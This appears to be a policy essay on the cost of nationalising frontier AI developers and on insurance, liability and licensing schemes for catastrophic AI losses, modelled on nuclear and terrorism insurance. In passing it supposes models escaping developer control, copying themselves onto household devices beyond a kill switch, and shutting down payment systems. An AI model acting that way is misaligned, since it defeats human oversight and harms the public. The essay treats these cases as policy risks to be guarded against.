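Anthropic's shares closed at $126 on 4 December. At that price, its existing shares were worth about $1.7 trillion, or $2.3 trillion including those it may still have to issue. OpenAI has no market price, but investors valued it at $1.25 trillion in November. Private buyers often pay around 30% above the market price to gain control of a company, and shareholders would probably ask a court for a similar premium. The table gives the cost in trillions of dollars.

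| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the latest value | 1.7 | 1.25 | 2.95 |
| With a 30% premium | 2.2 | 1.6 | 3.8 |

Without the premium, buying both companies would cost about $23,000 per American household. The government would presumably borrow the money, and interest at 4.5% would be about $133 billion a year. It would own two valuable companies in return, so the net cost could be far smaller, or negative if their profits grew as investors expect. But it would also be investing heavily in AI shares when it wanted the freedom to slow AI down.

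Buying shares on the stock market would not be enough to take over Anthropic, because the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would still control it. The government would have to persuade both to give up control, or Congress would have to pass a law to override them.

If the government bought the companies whole, it would take on their contracts. Anthropic has $895.4 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing, as well as loans and uncapped indemnities to customers. A 2025 agreement lets Microsoft use OpenAI's models until 2032, so buying OpenAI would not give the government exclusive control of them.

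The computing commitments should not simply be added to the price, because the company gets chips and data centres in return. They would become a loss if the government stopped training large models and could not find another use for the equipment.

Customers have less protection than suppliers. In 1918 the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output, including steel that a customer had contracted to buy below the market price. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the customer nothing. A business that had built its products on Claude might lose access without compensation if the government reserved all of Anthropic's computing power for itself.

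### How a company can owe more than it is worth and still cost a trillion dollars

If a developer's liability exceeded its value, its shares should be worth very little, and the government could buy them cheaply. Yet investors value Anthropic's shares at well over a trillion dollars, so either they are badly wrong or the liability is not a debt in the ordinary sense.

Catastrophic liability is a debt that the company will owe only if a catastrophe happens. A developer that earns $200 billion a year for shareholders who want a 10% return would be worth $2 trillion if there were no risk of catastrophe. With a 1% chance each year of an accident that ended the business for good, it would still be worth about $1.8 trillion. The chance would have to reach about 9% a year to halve the company's value. The size of the accident doesn't affect these figures, because under limited liability shareholders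 can lose no more than they invested.

A defender of nationalisation cannot use possible catastrophic liability to argue for a low price. Before an accident, the government would have to pay shareholders nearly the full value of a healthy business, and none of that money would go to potential victims. After an accident, it could acquire the company for almost nothing, but too late to prevent the harm, and the victims would still need compensation.

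The government would also be paying for the owners' freedom to put other people at risk. If the accident would cost $10 trillion, a law that charged the developer $100 billion a year for the expected harm would halve its profits and reduce its value to about $0.9 trillion. If the government bought the company without first passing such a law, it would pay the shareholders twice as much, and half of the price would reward them for not bearing the cost of that harm.

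Congress could lower the purchase price by imposing the charge before a takeover, since it generally owes shareholders nothing when a new tax or safety rule reduces profits. Courts would be suspicious if the charge applied only to companies Congress was about to buy. But if the charge or the rules made the developer safe enough, there would be much less reason to buy it.

### What a purchase would leave out

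Google, Meta and SpaceX also develop advanced AI inside much larger businesses. To nationalise their laboratories, the government would have to either separate the AI work from the rest of the company or buy a search engine, social networks or a rocket company too. Sanders's bill would give these companies 90 days to separate their AI work. That deadline looks unrealistic for Google, which uses the same data centres for AI and its other services and rents some of its computing power to Anthropic. A newly separated laboratory would have no market price, so a court would have to estimate what the government owed for it.

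The Sanders tax would reach well beyond the frontier developers, applying to any company with at least $200 million of annual receipts from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026) put Anthropic's value in June at $965 billion. Half of Anthropic and half of OpenAI would then have been worth about $900 billion together, roughly an eighth of the $7 trillion fund. Yet a laboratory that trained a dangerous model but sold almost nothing would escape the tax, because the threshold is based on receipts.

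The engineers could resign after a purchase, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to do when its board dismissed Altman in 2023. Many employees hold shares, so a purchase at market price could make them rich enough to retire or start a rival. California, where both companies are based, generally does not enforce agreements not to work for a competitor. Congress could forbid private companies from training frontier models, but that would be a licensing law, and some engineers could take their skills abroad.

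The law would not reach foreign developers. In *Andy Burnham's AI ambitions would give even Churchill pause*, Marr argues that if American companies stopped work, AI would leap ahead in China at DeepSeek and half a dozen other companies. His argument is much weaker against a state owner that continues the work with better safeguards than against one that stops it. American-owned companies also do some of their work abroad. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and British law lets ministers block acquisitions that threaten national security or impose conditions on them.

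Models that anyone can download are a harder problem. A state that bought the developer would own the company and perhaps the copyright, but it could not recall the copies. A regulator would have similar difficulty. On 30 November Amodei proposed mandatory audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to build the next. David Sacks objected that large laboratories could afford such rules but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) notes that safety advocates worry about those models because users who download and customise them can leave them with few guardrails.

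The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill from two congressmen, would require companies to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models in an emergency. HeadTopics' *Global AI Regulation and Control Measures Under Scrutiny* reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety company Apollo Research, doubts this would work reliably if a model had copied itself onto household devices. The government would face the same difficulty if it owned the company that made the model.

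## Covering catastrophic losses without state ownership

A government can pay for a catastrophe without owning the company that caused it. In the United States, a 1957 law sets out who would pay the victims of an accident at a privately owned nuclear power station. A similar law for AI could compensate the victims of a $100 billion accident, but it would leave most of a $10 trillion loss unpaid, and no scheme could pay anyone after human extinction. For the largest risks, the government would need the power to stop a developer before the harm occurs.

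### How the Price-Anderson Act works

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to ensure that victims of a nuclear accident could be compensated and that fear of enormous claims would not keep private companies out of the industry. It has extended the act several times, most recently until the end of 2065. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the coverage amounts in force in July 2025.

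The owner of each reactor site must buy $500 million of liability insurance from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. The policy also protects suppliers and contractors, so victims need not work out whether the operator or the maker of a faulty valve was to blame. The average site pays about $1.5 million a year, or 0.3% of the amount covered. Trout thought insurers might charge 6% to 10% for catastrophic AI cover.

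If an accident costs more than $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes this second layer as self-insurance by the industry. According to the American Nuclear Society, owners pay nothing into it until an accident happens, and then pay in annual instalments. Victims of a large accident could therefore wait years for some of the money. Once payments exceed 15% of the available funds, a federal court must approve a plan for distributing the rest, which stops the first claimants from emptying the fund.

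If claims look likely to exceed both layers, each owner can owe a further 5%, about $7.9 million per reactor. That brings the total to just over $16 billion, where the law caps the industry's liability. Above the cap, Congress has committed only to consider whether victims need more help. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which recommends a similar structure for AI, describes the government as a third layer of insurance, but the act does not guarantee victims any particular sum from the Treasury.

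Suppose a reactor accident does $5 billion of damage. Insurers would pay $500 million, and every reactor owner would pay about $47 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors would owe $474 million even if none of them had the accident. If the damage came to $30 billion, insurers and owners would pay just over $16 billion, and the victims would have to ask Congress for the remaining $14 billion or so.

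The nuclear regulator also requires $1.06 billion of insurance at each site to pay for making a damaged reactor safe and cleaning it up. It added this rule after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 because it worried that owners might be unable to afford the work. An AI law could similarly make developers fund the emergency response to an escaped model, such as tracing copies and repairing the systems it had entered, since compensation rules alone would not guarantee money for that work.

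The Price-Anderson Act goes further for the government's own contractors, requiring the Department of Energy to indemnify them in every contract that carries a risk of nuclear liability.

### Three Mile Island and the size of the subsidy

When the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down, private insurers had $140 million of cover available. They advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes and asked them to return any unspent money. Some families did, sending back several thousand dollars in all. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses. They paid about $71 million altogether in claims and legal costs. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident.

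This is good evidence that compulsory insurance can get money to people quickly after a moderate accident, but it shows little about a catastrophe, because the accident used only half of the first layer of insurance. The estimated compensation for Fukushima, about $65 billion, is roughly four times what the American scheme could raise today.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because it saves operators from paying for the worst accidents. Supporters such as the American Nuclear Society say the act costs taxpayers little, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that it has earned the government a modest net revenue. Both sides can be right, because uncompensated losses above the cap would fall mainly on people who live near reactors, and taxpayers would pay only if Congress voted to help.

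The size of the subsidy depends on the chance of an accident that has never happened in the United States. If such an accident did $100 billion of damage, $84 billion of it would be above the cap. The cap would then be worth $84,000 a year to a reactor's owner if the annual chance of the accident were one in a million, and $8.4 million a year if it were one in 10,000.

Published estimates vary just as widely. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at $22 million a year per reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008. Anyone pricing a cap on AI liability would have much less evidence than reactor engineers, who have studied accidents for decades and can calculate how often a pump or valve will fail.

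### Reinsurance for terrorism

Insurers and reinsurers abandoned terrorism cover after the attacks of September 2001 (American Bankers Association, *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*, ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Congress responded in 2002 with a programme that requires insurers to offer businesses this cover and has the government share the largest losses.

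An insurer pays terrorism claims up to 20% of its yearly premiums in the relevant lines of business. Above that, the Treasury pays 80% and the insurer 20%, if the industry's total losses are large enough to trigger the programme. An insurer with $1 billion of premiums and $1.2 billion of claims would pay $400 million (the first $200 million plus 20% of the remaining $1 billion), and the Treasury would pay $800 million. The government charges no premium in advance, but in many cases it must later recover its money through a surcharge on commercial policies. It stops paying once insured losses reach $100 billion in a year.

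The US terrorism insurance programme has revived the market, but it has never had a claim, according to its House sponsor, Mike Flood (Legal Newsline, *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*). The House voted 373–15 in June 2026 to extend it to 2034, and the Senate passed its own extension on 28 September (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). Both versions would add seven years, but they set different thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

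The programme has a serious weakness as a model for AI because its reinsurance is free. Terrorists do not buy the insurance, so charging for reinsurance would not have deterred them. AI developers, however, control much of the risk they create, and free reinsurance would spare them a cost that might otherwise make them more careful. The programme also reimburses insurers only for claims under policies that businesses have bought, so a similar programme for AI might give nothing to an injured third party without insurance.

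### Strict liability with a cap

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes adapting nuclear law to "critical AI occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Congress might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, or the target, such as a power grid.

The developer alone would be strictly liable for catastrophic losses. If a hospital's AI system caused such losses, patients would claim against the developer, not the hospital. Congress would cap the developer's liability and require it to buy insurance.

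Trout expects the insurance to correct for overconfidence. If several companies estimate the danger of a new model, the most optimistic will probably build it first and spend least on precautions, so the leading developer has probably underestimated the risk. An insurer would base the premium on its own estimate instead of the company's. Trout also expects insurers to pool their cover, as they do for nuclear reactors, which would give them a common interest in paying for safety research and lobbying for stricter rules.

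He defends the cap because bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, and argues that Congress should therefore set it well above what developers could afford. He doubts that a cap much greater than $200 billion would make them any more careful, and thinks it would mainly make them do less.

Developers' growing wealth has weakened this argument. With the money from its listing, Anthropic might be able to pay claims above a $200 billion cap. But a higher cap would widen the gap between what the law requires and what insurers can supply. Trout later estimated that insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, a tenth of the cap he discussed. In practice, Congress could require a few billion dollars of insurance and would have to find other ways to cover the rest.

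Exclusive liability also has a drawback. A hospital that ignored the developer's warnings would owe its patients nothing, and would pay only if the law let the developer recover some of the money from it. Trout answers that developers can prevent these accidents most cheaply, and that customers can do less about them as models become more autonomous. That seems right when a model escapes from its developer, but less so when a customer disables a safeguard.

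### The government as insurer of last resort

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government indemnify developers for losses that private insurers will not cover, and charge them a fee for each large training run. Participation would be compulsory above a threshold of computing power. Trout argues that because a government cannot credibly promise to let a vital industry collapse or to leave disaster victims without help, taxpayers already carry the risk, and developers should pay for it.

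Suppose a training run has a 0.1% chance of leading to a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm, and so the fee, is $10 billion. Halving the chance would save the developer $5 billion in fees. Without the fee, the same precaution would save the shareholders of a $1 trillion company only $500 million.

The fee has to reflect the risk, and past indemnity fees did not. The government used to charge nuclear operators according to their reactors' maximum power output, so an operator could cut its fee by building a smaller reactor but not by running it more safely. Trout would base the AI fee on a regular survey of experts, including the developers.

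To make people answer honestly and with some effort, he would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. The method then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. In its simplest form, the score for an answer is

log (share who gave it ÷ share people predicted would give it).

If experts predict that 20% of them will call a run dangerous and 35% do, the answer "dangerous" earns a positive score. An expert who believes the run is dangerous will tend to think that others have seen the same evidence, and that people who haven't will underestimate how many share her view. She therefore expects an honest answer to score best. A developer could still gain by playing down its own risk, so the agency could ignore that developer's answer about itself when setting its fee. The agency could also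 count the developer's answers about its rivals, whose answers could likewise raise the developer's fee.

The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching formula that favours projects with wide support. Trout recommends calculating each project's funding by adding the square roots of the contributions and squaring the total. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $16 million, with the government adding $12 million. A project with $4 million from a single developer would receive no public money. The formula helps fund research that every company can copy, since no company has much reason to fund it alone.

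The weakest part of the plan is that a truth serum rewards honesty, and honest experts can still be wrong. If nearly all of them overlook the same danger, the survey will produce a fee that looks reliable but is badly wrong, and there is no record of past disasters to correct it. A rough fee may still be better than none, since charging nothing prices the risk at zero.

The promised indemnity also creates moral hazard. Once a developer has paid the fee for a training run, the government bears the loss, and the developer has less reason to be careful until its next fee. Trout has since described a related problem, "charity hazard", in which companies take more risks because they expect a rescue. If politicians kept the fee low to help the industry, the scheme could be worse than having none.

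### Making rivals pay

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that when a developer causes a catastrophe it cannot fully pay for, all other frontier developers pay the remainder. Each company's share would depend on its risk, judged by measures such as computing power and AI revenue. American states already have a similar arrangement for insurers, in which surviving companies help pay the policyholders of one that fails.

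If a developer left $100 billion in damages unpaid and a rival's share was 25%, the rival would owe $25 billion for an accident it did not cause. Developers would therefore want to know what their competitors were doing. Friedman expects them to audit each other, share tools for controlling their models and perhaps set up a joint insurer. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) suggests such an insurer, which would enforce standards and have members review each other's incidents.

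Nuclear operators offer some evidence that this can work. After the Three Mile Island accident, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. Trout cites a case in which a utility ignored the institute's warnings. The institute took them to the utility's board and the government regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. But utilities could seldom take each other's customers, so they had much less to lose by sharing their methods than AI companies do.

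The plan makes companies liable for accidents they may have no power to prevent. Anthropic could discover that a competitor was about to release a dangerous model and still be unable to stop it. Friedman relies on agreements between the companies, with an exemption from competition law if necessary. A developer that expected to be first with a very profitable model could refuse to sign. The plan would be much more convincing if members could ask a regulator to suspend a rival.

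The arrangement limits moral hazard because a developer would normally have to spend everything it had before its rivals owed anything. Friedman would allow exceptions for a company whose collapse might be dangerous, for instance because a foreign competitor could hire its staff. Those exceptions would weaken the incentive to avoid causing losses, although he suggests the company could repay its rivals over time.

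Large technology companies might also avoid paying for a catastrophe. Google could put its AI laboratory into a subsidiary with few assets, and limited liability would protect the rest of the business. To prevent this, Congress would have to make parent companies liable too.

### Rehearsing the losses

None of these schemes can set sensible prices without estimates of the potential damage. Once a year, the terrorism programme requires insurers to estimate the damage from a hypothetical attack, and Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want the government to do the same for AI.

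In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The Treasury specifies the crash site and the types of building affected, and insurers work out what they and the government would owe. In one earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, total losses exceeded $240 billion. Almost all insurers in the market have to take part, and the whole programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year to run.

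An AI version might describe a model that copies itself out of a laboratory and shuts down payment systems. Insurers would learn how many of their policies one failure could affect, and officials might find weak points they could fix cheaply. Carpenter and colleagues also think estimating the cost of each scenario would discourage the least plausible fears. The exercise would not compensate victims or put direct pressure on developers.

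They acknowledge that AI disasters might be global and set off further disasters, which would make their cost far harder to estimate than that of one attack on Virginia. They reply that insurers also thought terrorism was uninsurable in 2001, and that a bioweapon or cyberattack would do similar kinds of damage whether or not AI was involved. This is a fair answer for most scenarios. A bigger limitation is that the exercise estimates an event's cost but not its probability. Insurers need both to set a premium, and for AI the probability is harder to estimate.

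### Three accidents under one scheme

The ideas can fit together in layers that cover the sums courts order a developer to pay. For example, the developer might have to hold $2 billion of insurance, the amount that Trout thinks would make an insurer take an interest in safety. The developer would then pay up to $28 billion from its own assets, five other developers would pay up to $8 billion each, and a state backstop would cover the rest, up to a total of $1 trillion. All of these amounts are assumptions.

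| Who pays | Loss of $10bn | Loss of $100bn | Loss of $10tn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers, first $2bn | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The developer, next $28bn | 8 | 28 | 28 |
| Five other developers, next $40bn | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| State backstop, next $930bn | 0 | 30 | 930 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 9,000 |

The developer and its insurers can pay for the $10 billion accident without the state's help. The $100 billion accident leaves $70 billion of liability that they can't pay, and the other developers and the state cover it. The victims receive everything the court awarded them, and all six companies remain private.

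In the $10 trillion disaster, victims receive 10% of what they are owed, nearly all of it from taxpayers. Congress could pay more by raising the backstop's limit. Nationalising the developer beforehand would not provide more money, because the state would be drawing on the same taxes and would already have spent some of them on the shares.

The price of the backstop also affects how much harm the developer has reason to prevent. In the same example, suppose the developer has a 1% chance each year of causing the $100 billion accident and a 0.1% chance of causing the $10 trillion one. The state would pay out an average of $1.23 billion a year. A fee of that size would protect taxpayers, and a company with Anthropic's revenue could easily afford it. But the expected harm from the two accidents is $11 billion a year. To give the developer a reason to prevent all of it, the state would have to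 charge for the full expected harm, as Trout proposes, and not just for the part it has promised to compensate.

Such a scheme covers only what courts award. Congress could also pay other victims fixed sums without requiring proof of causation, as it did for people exposed to nuclear fallout, but this would exhaust each layer of coverage sooner.

### What Congress is considering

Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reported in October 2026 that some industry officials have called for a government backstop. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said in the same article that the biggest developers are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". As of early December, no member of Congress appeared to have introduced a bill to create a backstop.

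Several proposals would instead increase developers' liability. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (Stone, 2026) describes a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn that would expose developers to strict liability as well as negligence claims, and would stop them from unreasonably limiting their liability by contract. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that a House Democrat published a draft in October meant to make it easier to sue developers. On its own, such a law could widen the liability gap, because developers would owe more without being able to pay more.

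The draft of the bipartisan Great American AI Act would make large developers report serious safety incidents to the government and would authorise $100 million a year for a federal centre that tests AI systems, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. An insurer of last resort would need the information from both the reports and the tests. The draft would also stop states from regulating the development of frontier models, although they could still regulate models already in use.

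### Harm that money cannot repair

Compensation moves a loss from the victim to someone better able to bear it. This works well when a worm destroys a company's computers, because the company can buy new ones, but poorly when someone dies. Trout also admits that even governments could not pay the damages from a disaster that threatened human existence.

Some less extreme harms, such as the worldwide spread of a new virus, are also irreversible. A fund could support the victims of the first outbreak and would then face claims from the next.

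A risk-based fee and Weil's punitive damages for near misses can still discourage such harm, because both make a developer pay before a catastrophe, when the money can still be collected. But a fee also allows any developer that can afford it to go ahead. If a training run would earn $50 billion and the fee is $10 billion, the developer will pay and take the risk. That is reasonable if the experts have priced the danger correctly and society could recover from the accident. If the accident could end human life, most people would probably want someone to have the power to forbid the training run, whatever the developer is willing to pay.

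A regulator with licensing powers could block a large training run or a release until the developer showed that it had done certain tests, protected the model from theft and bought the required insurance. It could also send in inspectors and suspend the licence if the developer broke the conditions. The US already combines licensing with a compensation scheme for nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act provides for compensation after an accident, and the regulator can use its licensing powers to close a reactor before an accident happens.

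Anthropic's draft bill would create a narrower power. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a danger to the Commerce Department, which would then have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill.

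The difference between this power and a licence matters most when the evidence is poor. If evaluators thought a model had somewhere between a 0.01% and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the government would struggle to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent, and the developer could release the model. Under a licence, the developer would have to wait until better tests had narrowed the range. But a licence would also delay many safe models, including some that could have saved lives.

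In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) doubts that a central regulator could keep up with the technology. He would let the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. Competing bodies might well find better methods than a single agency. Ball also sensibly suggests overseeing whole companies rather than individual models, because developers alter their models almost weekly.

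Certification under Ball's system is voluntary, so a careless developer could decline it. People hurt by misuse of a certified model would also lose a claim against the company best able to pay. Ball includes safeguards to stop certifiers from competing to be lenient, but his system would be better suited to catastrophic risks if certification were compulsory and gave no protection from lawsuits. Private certifiers would then do much of the testing, while a public regulator kept the power to forbid a training run.
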